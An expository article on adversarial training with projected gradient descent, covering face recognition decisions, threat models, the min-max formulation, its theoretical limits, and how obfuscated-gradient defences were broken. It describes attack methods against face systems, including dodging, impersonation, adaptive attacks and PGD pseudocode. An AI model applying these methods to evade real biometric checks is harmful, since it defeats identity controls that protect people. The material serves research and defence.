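# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and its limits for face recognition

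## How face recognition models decide, and what it means to attack one

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool. At each step of training, an algorithm alters the inputs so that the network gets them wrong, and the network then learns the correct answers for the altered versions. The standard form finds the alterations by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts an input to raise the model's error while keeping the total change inside a small, mathematically defined set. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories such as cats and trucks. Face recognition systems instead compare two faces, usually of people who don't appear in the training data, and an attacker can try to mislead them by wearing glasses as well as by altering pixels. Whether adversarial training helps face recognition depends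 on how these systems reach a decision.

### From photograph to decision

At an automated border gate, a camera photographs a traveller, and a detector finds the rectangle of the image that contains her face. An alignment step then locates a few landmarks on the face and moves them to standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five landmarks and cropped each face to 112 by 112 pixels. A convolutional neural network turns the crop into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers in ArcFace, which the system scales to length one. The embedding is useful only when compared with another, so the system also computes the embedding of the enrolled image, here the passport photograph, and measures the distance between the two. If the distance is below a threshold, the gate opens.

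*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), an early embedding model from Google, measured how close two faces were by the squared Euclidean distance between their vectors. For vectors of length one, this runs from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite). Other systems use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which carries the same information because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. In a handful of example pairs with awkward lighting and poses, a squared distance threshold of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.45, correctly separated pairs of the same person from pairs of different people.

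A border gate performs verification, which takes a single comparison to test a claimed identity. Searching a police watch-list is identification. The system compares the new image (the probe) with every person in a gallery and returns either the closest person or nobody.

*SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) calls recognition closed-set when everyone the system will meet was in the training data, and open-set when the test faces belong to people who were not in it. An office door for forty employees could run on a closed-set model, an ordinary classifier with forty outputs. A border gate has to compare embeddings because it meets people who were not in the training data. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) instead calls a search open-set when the person in the probe image may be missing from the gallery, whatever the training data contained. *FaceSec*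 (Tong, Chen and colleagues), a framework for testing face systems under attack, uses the definition based on training data and reports that open-set systems were more vulnerable than closed-set ones under different types of attack.

Even an open-set model usually learns by classification. During training it sorts photographs by person, and one of Deng and colleagues' datasets has 85,000 people. Afterwards the engineers discard the classifying layer and keep the embeddings. Margin losses deliberately make the classification harder. ArcFace adds a fixed angle to the one between a photograph's embedding and the direction that represents its person, while *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a fixed amount from the cosine of that angle. To classify correctly despite the margin, the network has to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people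 far apart.

### Where the threshold comes from

Any threshold trades one error against another. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as the same person, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. An operator normally fixes the false match rate and accepts the false non-match rate that results. To set the threshold, the operator computes the distances for many pairs of different people, sorts them, and puts the threshold where the permitted share falls below it. With a million such pairs and a permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold sits between the 100th and 101st smallest distances.

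Deng and colleagues report that ArcFace accepted 95.6% of same-person comparisons at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on IJB-C, a public test with 19,557 same-person comparisons and about 15.6 million different-person ones. That is about 1,560 wrong acceptances and 860 wrong refusals. Border control requires a lower false match rate. ROC (2025), an American vendor, quotes its border results from the tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

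In identification, false matches increase with the size of the gallery. At one false match per million comparisons, a search among a million strangers yields one false match on average. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore reports a false positive identification rate that depends on both the number of people enrolled and the threshold. A threshold that works well for verification may not work for searches. Günther and colleagues found that plain cosine similarity performed well when every probe showed someone in the gallery, but poorly when some probes showed strangers.

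Robustness studies sometimes set thresholds differently from operators. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face models, gave each model the threshold that was optimal on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs. For its public ArcFace model, this was a squared distance of 1.432, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.284. A system tuned to one false match in a million would normally require a higher similarity, so impersonating somebody would be harder, and escaping recognition easier, than the benchmark's figures suggest.

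### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, although a person would still judge it correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label several unrelated pictures "ostrich" with changes that were hard to see.

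Random noise is much less effective. On images of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make them hardly readable still left about half correctly classified, while deliberate alterations with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. More surprisingly, an attacker can build examples on one model and use them to fool another. When Szegedy and colleagues built examples against one small digit network and tested them on another with fewer units, the second network misclassified 20.3% of them. Stronger random noise caused it no errors.

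Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the fact that much of what a network computes is close to a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input changes by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the changes push the sum the same way. The total shift is ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. A colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values, so changing each of them in this way by one brightness level out of 255 shifts such a sum about 148 times as far as changing a single value, with a weight of average size, from 0 to 255.

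This reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the model's loss responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One such step, with ε equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed how GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, labeled an image.

Margin losses train a face model to keep different people apart, but Yang and colleagues found that two of them, ArcFace and CosFace, did not substantially improve robustness despite their accuracy. Wang and colleagues had earlier suggested that a margin around the decision boundary makes a small disturbance near it less likely to cause an error. However, the margin separates the embeddings of ordinary photographs, and an attacker searches beyond these for images in which a slight change of pixels moves the embedding a long way.

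### Threat models

Saying that a model "resists attack" means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change.

An attacker usually wants either to avoid being recognised, like a fugitive passing a surveillance camera, or to be taken for a chosen other person, such as the owner of a locked phone. The first is called dodging and the second impersonation. In dodging, the attacker alters his image to increase the distance between its embedding and that of another photograph of himself until it exceeds the threshold. In impersonation, he reduces the distance to the embedding of a photograph of the victim until it falls below the threshold. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder, which makes geometric sense because almost any direction in the embedding space leads away from the attacker's own face, while few lead towards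 a particular other person's.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the distance. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, but can send images to the system and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them to fool the target too. Tong and colleagues also tested attackers with partial knowledge, giving them the target's training data in some tests and its network architecture in others. Knowing the architecture helped significantly more than having the training data.

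The last part of a threat model is the perturbation set, the set of changes that the attacker may make. It might contain faint noise spread over the whole image, or drastic changes confined to one region, such as those made by wearing printed glasses or a patterned mask. Tong and colleagues write the altered image as x + Mδ, where x is the original, δ is the change, and M is a grid with ones where changes are allowed and zeros elsewhere. For stickers on the cheeks and forehead, the ones cover about 20% of the image.

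A worn object also enters the pipeline before the camera takes the picture. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, separate digital attacks, which alter pixels after the camera captures the image, from physical ones, which alter what the camera photographs. Many experiments fall between the two, testing physically realizable attacks, which are digital simulations of something a person could print and wear. Tong and colleagues point out that such a simulation tends to overstate the threat, because the simulated attacker faces fewer constraints than one who must print a sticker and stand in front of a lens.

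### Measuring a change

For faint noise, defining the perturbation set requires a measure of size and a limit on that size, called the budget ε. The two most common measures are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an image has four grey pixels with the values 100, 120, 130 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

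| Altered image | Change to each pixel | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104, 116, 134, 196 | +4, −4, +4, −4 | 4 | √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8 |
| 100, 120, 138, 200 | 0, 0, +8, 0 | 8 | √64 = 8 |

The two changes have the same ℓ2 norm, but the single-pixel change has twice the ℓ∞ norm of the evenly spread one. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 4 would allow only the evenly spread change.

On a real face crop, a worn object makes a much larger change than faint noise. Shifting all 37,632 values by 8 levels gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1,550. A sticker that covers a fifth of the crop and changes the values beneath it by 100 levels has an ℓ∞ norm of 100 and an ℓ2 norm of about 8,700. The sticker is far outside both limits, so training a model against the noise does not expose it to changes like this.

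### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may alter each input within a stated perturbation set. Face recognition papers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the verdict he wants, and its value depends on the denominator. Suppose a model judges 900 of 1,000 face pairs correctly, and an attack overturns 400 of those verdicts. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Yang and colleagues' formula divides by all pairs and counts every wrong verdict after the attack, including the 100 that were wrong beforehand, so it gives a success rate of 50%. Attacking only the 900 correctly judged pairs would give 44%. The gap between the two rates widens as clean accuracy falls, which matters for any defence that lowers clean accuracy.

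Robust accuracy is meaningful only when reported with its perturbation set, because the same model can have almost any robust accuracy between two extremes, depending on the attacker's budget. It equals clean accuracy at a budget of zero and collapses at a budget of 255, where the attacker can replace one photograph with another. Yang and colleagues therefore search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image, and plot the success rate against the budget.

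In the first experiments with adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on handwritten digits under their fast gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, a robust accuracy of 82.1%. Their ε was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness levels out of 255. Digits remain readable after such a change because each pixel is in effect either ink or paper, but the same change would be obvious in a photograph of a face. The attack also takes only one step. A search of the same perturbation set with more steps could find errors that one step misses, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than 82.1%.

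## The min-max problem and how projected gradient descent approximates it

Robust accuracy depends on the most damaging change that an attacker can find, so training for robust accuracy means searching for that change too. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this aim as one optimization problem, and much later work on adversarial training starts from it:

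min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the change the attacker adds. S is the perturbation set, for example all changes with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8 brightness levels. θ stands for the network's parameters. L is the loss, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%. The "max" is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on one image, E averages this over the images the network will process, and the "min" chooses the parameters that make this average as low as possible. Without δ and the max, the formula describes ordinary training. In either case, engineers average over a training set instead of all possible images.

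The formula contains an attack inside a training problem. The inner maximization holds the network fixed and looks for the change that raises its loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower the loss the attack achieves. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of their online tutorial, Kolter and Mądry stress that the attacker moves second and can tailor the change to the parameters. The objective therefore assumes a white-box attacker.

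Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1945 about decision rules that minimize the maximum risk. Robust optimization, which was studied for decades before deep learning researchers took it up, applies the same principle to decisions that must work even in the worst case within a specified set.

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Take the weights w = (2, −1) and the input x = (1, 0.5), whose correct label is y = +1. The sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying it by the label gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. (The margins in ArcFace and CosFace are something else.)

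Suppose the attacker may change each input by up to ε. The loss rises as the margin falls, and each input affects the margin separately. Lowering the first input by ε reduces the margin by 2ε, and raising the second by ε reduces it by another ε. The largest possible reduction is therefore 3ε. In general, it is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

| Budget ε | Worst change δ | Altered input | Margin | Logistic loss |
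|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | (−0.4, +0.4) | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | (−0.6, +0.6) | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 | 0.85 |

Below a budget of 0.5, nobody can make this classifier err on this input, however clever the attack. Above 0.5, somebody can.

The outer problem then amounts to ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The weights (1.5, 0) would give the example the same margin of 1.5 on the unaltered input with half the ‖w‖₁, and at ε = 0.6 the margin would still be 0.6. Training against the worst case therefore favours weights that produce their margin with a small ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The adversarial penalty is instead inside the loss, and it fades once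 the model classifies an example with a large margin.

On images of handwritten digits, the subtracted term can exceed nearly every margin. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images. It misclassified 99% under the exact worst-case change at ε = 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

### Climbing the loss in steps

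A deep network has no such formula, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. PGD follows the slope a little way, measures it again, and continues. Each step computes

new image = Π( current image + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how the loss responds to each pixel value at the current image. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every pixel moves by the same step size α. Π is the projection, which returns the result to the nearest point in the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For an ℓ2 budget, it means shrinking δ to length ε whenever it is longer. The method climbs the loss, and owes the word "descent" to the equivalent description of descending the negative of the loss.

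On the linear classifier with ε = 0.4, PGD finds the corner that the formula gave. The run in the table starts from an arbitrary point in the set and uses α = 0.25.

| Step | δ before projection | δ after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.20, −0.10) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (−0.05, 0.15) | (−0.05, 0.15) | 1.25 |
| 2 | (−0.30, 0.40) | (−0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (−0.55, 0.65) | (−0.40, 0.40) | 0.30 |

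Further steps push δ out of the set again, and the projection brings it back to the same corner.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with a single step of size ε from the unaltered image. On a linear classifier, that step reaches the worst allowed perturbation. On a neural network, the slope of the loss at the starting image may be a poor guide to the loss several brightness levels away. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 8, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered test images and 95.1% of those altered by FGSM, but 0.0% of those altered by PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting to the very restricted set of examples that the one-step attack produces. When trained on PGD examples instead, the same architecture kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step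 PGD attack. When ε is smaller, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, and FGSM is then a reasonable attack to train against.

### The training loop

PGD adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, it runs the attack on the current network, then updates the network on the altered images.

```
ε = 8/255,  α = 2/255,  K = 7

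repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of labelled images
    for each image x with label y:
        δ = random values between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:
            g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the image
            δ = δ + α · sign(g)
            clip δ to [−ε, ε], and x + δ to the legal pixel range
    G = average over the batch of the gradient of
        L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ, with δ held fixed
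    θ = θ − learning rate · G
```

Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, and seven to ten steps are typical at this budget. On handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Each step requires another gradient computation, so the number of steps largely determines how much computation the method needs.

A pixel can move from its original value to the limit of 8 levels in four steps of 2. The other three steps allow for a change of direction or a random start on the wrong side of the original value. They aren't always enough, since a pixel that starts at −8 can only reach +6 in seven steps.

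Kolter and Mądry explain that without the random start, every attack would begin at the unaltered image, and the network could learn a loss that is almost flat there but steep nearby, leaving the attack no useful gradient. According to Mądry and colleagues, restarting the attack several times on each batch would add little, because each image gets a new random start every time it reappears in training.

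### Why training can treat the attack as fixed

The worst δ may change when the parameters θ change, but the update of θ holds δ fixed and computes an ordinary gradient at the altered image. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from the 1960s, justifies this. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss over S on one example. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. If only one change δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed.

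The linear classifier can be used to check this. At ε = 0.4, its worst-case margin is w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 0.4(|w₁| + |w₂|). At w = (2, −1), this margin grows by 0.6 per unit of w₁ and by 0.9 per unit of w₂. If the altered input is held fixed at its worst value, (0.6, 0.9), the margin becomes 0.6w₁ + 0.9w₂, which grows at the same two rates. The rates match because a small change in the weights does not move the worst corner, so they can be calculated as if the corner were fixed.

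Neural networks violate the theorem's conditions in several ways, the mildest being that their loss is not smooth everywhere. ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, create kinks in the loss where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up zero volume, so training should almost never land on one. This argument is weaker for an attack than for a random point, because an attack climbs towards a maximum, which may be a kink at the top of a ridge.

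PGD also stops at a local maximum, which may be lower than the maximum over S. Mądry and colleagues answer that this point is still the maximum over some smaller region, and that the theorem applies there. The update then lowers the loss around the example PGD found, which is progress if the network misclassifies that example, but the argument does not cover the rest of S. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal attack can make the outer update misleading. Kolter and Mądry found that, in practice, how well training works depends directly on how well the attack solves the inner problem.

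The most serious difficulty arises when several changes tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against a nonzero gradient at any one of these changes lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that this is false. The original proof established that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. If that loss were smooth, it would fall in the opposite direction, but a maximum over tied changes has a kink, where the loss can rise in both directions.

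Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a minimal example. The parameter is a single number t and the loss is t × δ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |t|. At t = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to t, but a gradient descent step to t = −0.1 raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1.

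No step could have helped in the example above, because 0 is already the best value of t. But an update can lower the worst-case margin even when a better step exists, as a linear classifier shows. Let w = (2, 0), x = (1, 0), y = +1 and ε = 0.6. The second weight is zero, so changing the second input does not affect the margin, and the attack may happen to return the perturbation (−0.6, +0.6). The update then moves the weights in the direction (0.4, 0.6). The change in the first weight raises the worst-case margin by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 per unit of step. The change in the second weight lowers it by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because that weight is now positive and an attack can exploit the second input. The worst-case margin therefore falls however small the step, although raising the first weight alone would have improved it.

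Latorre and colleagues propose an update that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples for the same image. The exact direction depends on every maximizer, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that there can be infinitely many, so the method approximates the direction from a finite number. On CIFAR-10, the method made networks robust faster early in training if they had smooth activations and no batch normalization, a common layer that rescales intermediate values. For networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, plain PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Their counterexample disproves the corollary but does not show how often ordinary training takes a harmful step. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout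 training.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Seven steps of PGD from one random start would be a weak attack if some runs ended in much lower local maxima than others. Mądry and colleagues tested for this on five examples from the test sets of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each example, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ set and ran it until the loss stopped rising, on both normally and adversarially trained networks.

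The final losses clustered tightly on both kinds of network, without outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained ones. The runs nevertheless ended at different maxima, so the loss has many separate peaks of similar height. The distances between these maxima were close to those between random points in the set, and the perturbations were nearly orthogonal. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

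A single run of PGD finds about as high a loss as 100,000 runs would, so the attack used in training is nearly as strong as one that takes far more computation. But the loss has many peaks of similar height, which is where the argument from Danskin's theorem is weakest. Even if exact ties are rare, an update of ordinary size that lowers one peak can raise a neighbouring one.

The experiment also bounds how common better starting points can be. If 3 in every 100,000 starting points had led to a much higher loss, a sample of 100,000 would have had only about a 5% chance of missing them all. Such points must be rare, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much larger values may exist. They claim only that these maxima are hard to find with gradients.

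### Is PGD the strongest attack that uses gradients?

Based on the clustering, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, which they call a first-order adversary, would not find significantly higher maxima than PGD. PGD would then be "universal" among such attacks, and a network that resists it would resist them all.

The conjecture requires the losses to cluster in general. Besides the five examples with 100,000 restarts, Mądry and colleagues plotted 20 restarts for further examples, with similar results. All of these images are small (a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, about a twelfth as many as an ArcFace crop), and the networks were classifiers with ten classes. Clustering would have to be tested separately for a face model, whose attacker raises or lowers a distance between embeddings.

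The conjecture also extends the result from PGD to other gradient attacks. The restarts varied only the starting point, whereas other attacks can change the loss function or the form of the step. Mądry and colleagues tested one attack with a different loss, designed by Carlini and Wagner. It left the PGD-trained network with 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% under the strongest PGD attack tested. This supports the conjecture, but a test of one alternative is weak evidence about attacks that had not yet been invented.

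An attack that perfectly maximizes the loss could still be weak, because a high loss does not guarantee a misclassification. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case with many classes. With ten classes, suppose one change to the input spreads the network's probabilities almost evenly, leaving the correct class just ahead with 11%. The cross-entropy is 2.21, but the answer is still right. Another change gives the correct class 49% and a wrong one 51%, so the answer is wrong even though the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first change and fail.

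Robey and colleagues recommend that the attacker instead maximize the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score, trying each wrong class in turn. A positive gap is an error by definition. They report that this attack matches AutoAttack, a leading combination of attacks, against robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their example concerns possible outputs and doesn't establish how often an attacker would face such a choice with a real network, but it does show that PGD can miss an existing error even if it finds the highest loss. The mismatch between loss and error affects the outer problem too. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) characterize which losses can replace the error rate in two-class problems without changing the solution that training aims at.

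Real attackers don't have to use gradients. Mądry and colleagues justify considering only attackers who do by comparing their approach to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power rather than all conceivable ones. They also note that gradient methods solve the vast majority of optimization problems in machine learning. They regard black-box attackers as weaker still, but an attacker who ignores gradients can succeed after PGD has stalled if the gradients don't point towards real errors.

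The conjecture is best read as a well-supported estimate of what gradient attacks could do to these networks in 2017. It gave researchers good reason to train against PGD, but much less reason to stop looking for other attacks.

### From an exact solution to an approximate one

If the inner problem were solved exactly, a highest loss over S below ln 2, or about 0.69, would guarantee that no change in S can make the classifier err on that image. This is because a classifier that errs gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2. Similarly, if the average worst-case loss is 0.07, at most about one image in ten has an adversarial example in S. The guarantee is useful only when training reaches a low loss, and even the best parameters may still leave a high loss when the network is small or the budget is large. A guarantee based on the average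 over the training images also applies only to those images.

PGD cannot supply this guarantee, because it gives only a lower bound on the highest loss. In the linear example, suppose the budget is 0.6 and the attack stops after the second step in the table above. The margin at that point is 0.5, so the classifier looks safe, but the worst allowed change lowers the margin to −0.3. For a linear classifier, anyone can check the attack's result against the formula. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) notes that for a neural network the inner problem is computationally intractable in general. A failed attack may therefore mean either that the network is robust or that the search was too weak.

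Theorists have proved more for simpler models. Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* proves that the inner PGD attack converges for two-layer networks if the usual loss is replaced with one that bounds the error from below. Its result for the whole training process also assumes that the data are linearly separable. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), proves that training may never converge, even with a linear classifier, if attacker and defender take turns giving their best response to each other. The game has a provably robust equilibrium, but this alternation can fail to reach it. The standard training loop changes the parameters only slightly at each turn, so the result warns of a possible problem but doesn't directly describe that loop.

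Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the highest loss in the inner problem and trains the network to lower that bound. If the bound is low enough, no allowed change to the input can cause an error. However, the bound can be very loose, and training a network to satisfy it may reduce accuracy unnecessarily. Kolter and Mądry report that PGD training produces models with better clean accuracy than certified training does, and better robust accuracy against the strongest attacks they could run.

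## Why it made image classifiers more robust when other defences failed

PGD training only approximately solves the min-max problem, but its results remained valid when those of most rival defences did not. Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, then measured their accuracy under attacks of different strength.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
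|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples built on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

After ordinary training, the MNIST network correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits, but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images, about eight points more than PGD training. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness of their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network significant but "still far from satisfactory".

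Restarting the attack on MNIST lowered accuracy more than the tight clustering of losses would suggest. With 40 steps, using twenty random starts instead of one reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. The restarts may find only slightly higher losses, but a slight increase is enough to cause a borderline digit to be misclassified.

The gains also required large networks. Each image is a point surrounded by a box of allowed perturbations, and PGD training needs a decision boundary that separates the boxes. A straight line that separates two groups of points, which would be enough for ordinary training, may cut through the boxes around them. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained on PGD examples gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.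 The loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks grew.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences appeared at the same time, some with better reported results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they removed or corrupted the slope that attacks follow but left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients were Mądry and colleagues' PGD training and another form of adversarial training.

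Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that failed, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, and a slightly larger one makes it jump, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding reportedly achieved 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's answer, but substituted a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for PGD training without any encoding. The network had learned to resist only the weak attack that the defenders used in training.

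Randomness can also hide a gradient. One defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros before classification, so a gradient computed for one size and position was of little use for the next. The strongest attack its designers tried left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random transformations and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%. Another defence, PixelDefend, used a generative model to clean up each image, a long computation in which the gradient vanishes. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the clean-up step returned its input unchanged, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

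Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, had little effect on PGD-trained networks because those networks already have usable gradients. An attacker can follow the gradient to increase the loss without any workaround, and training has lowered the highest loss he can find that way.

Athalye and colleagues also describe signs of a hidden gradient. One-step attacks may work better than attacks with many steps, or black-box attacks better than white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Random sampling may find errors that gradient attacks miss, and accuracy may stay above zero however large a perturbation is allowed. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows neither of the first two signs. PGD lowers its accuracy more than FGSM does, and seven white-box PGD steps leave 50.0% accuracy, compared with 64.2%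 for examples built on a copy of the network.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an adaptive attack for every new defence takes skill and time. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, an automatic test that needs no tuning, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

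Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD. Both start with steps twice the size of the budget. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step size and continue from the best point found so far. One version maximizes cross-entropy. The other maximizes a loss that Croce and Hein designed because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish even when nobody intended to hide it. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score 2 higher than the only other class. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes none of its answers, but the wrong class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. The new loss divides the gap between the leading scores by another difference of scores, so the factor of 100 cancels. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy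 version and 41.16% under the version with the new loss.

Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. For Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model, which has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The cross-entropy version of PGD alone lowered it to 44.75%, so most of the drop came from running PGD better, and the other attacks lowered it by less than one more point. This is good evidence for the conjecture that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD on such a network.

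The result on MNIST is less clear-cut. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 90.57%. By Athalye and colleagues' criterion, this is a symptom of a partly hidden gradient. The symptom is mild, since all four attacks together lowered accuracy only from the reported 89.62% to 88.50%.

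Adversarial training does not guarantee a good result either. Feature scattering, a variant that generates its training examples differently, fell from a reported robust accuracy of 60.6% on CIFAR-10 to 36.64%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reported that a fast one-step training method scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

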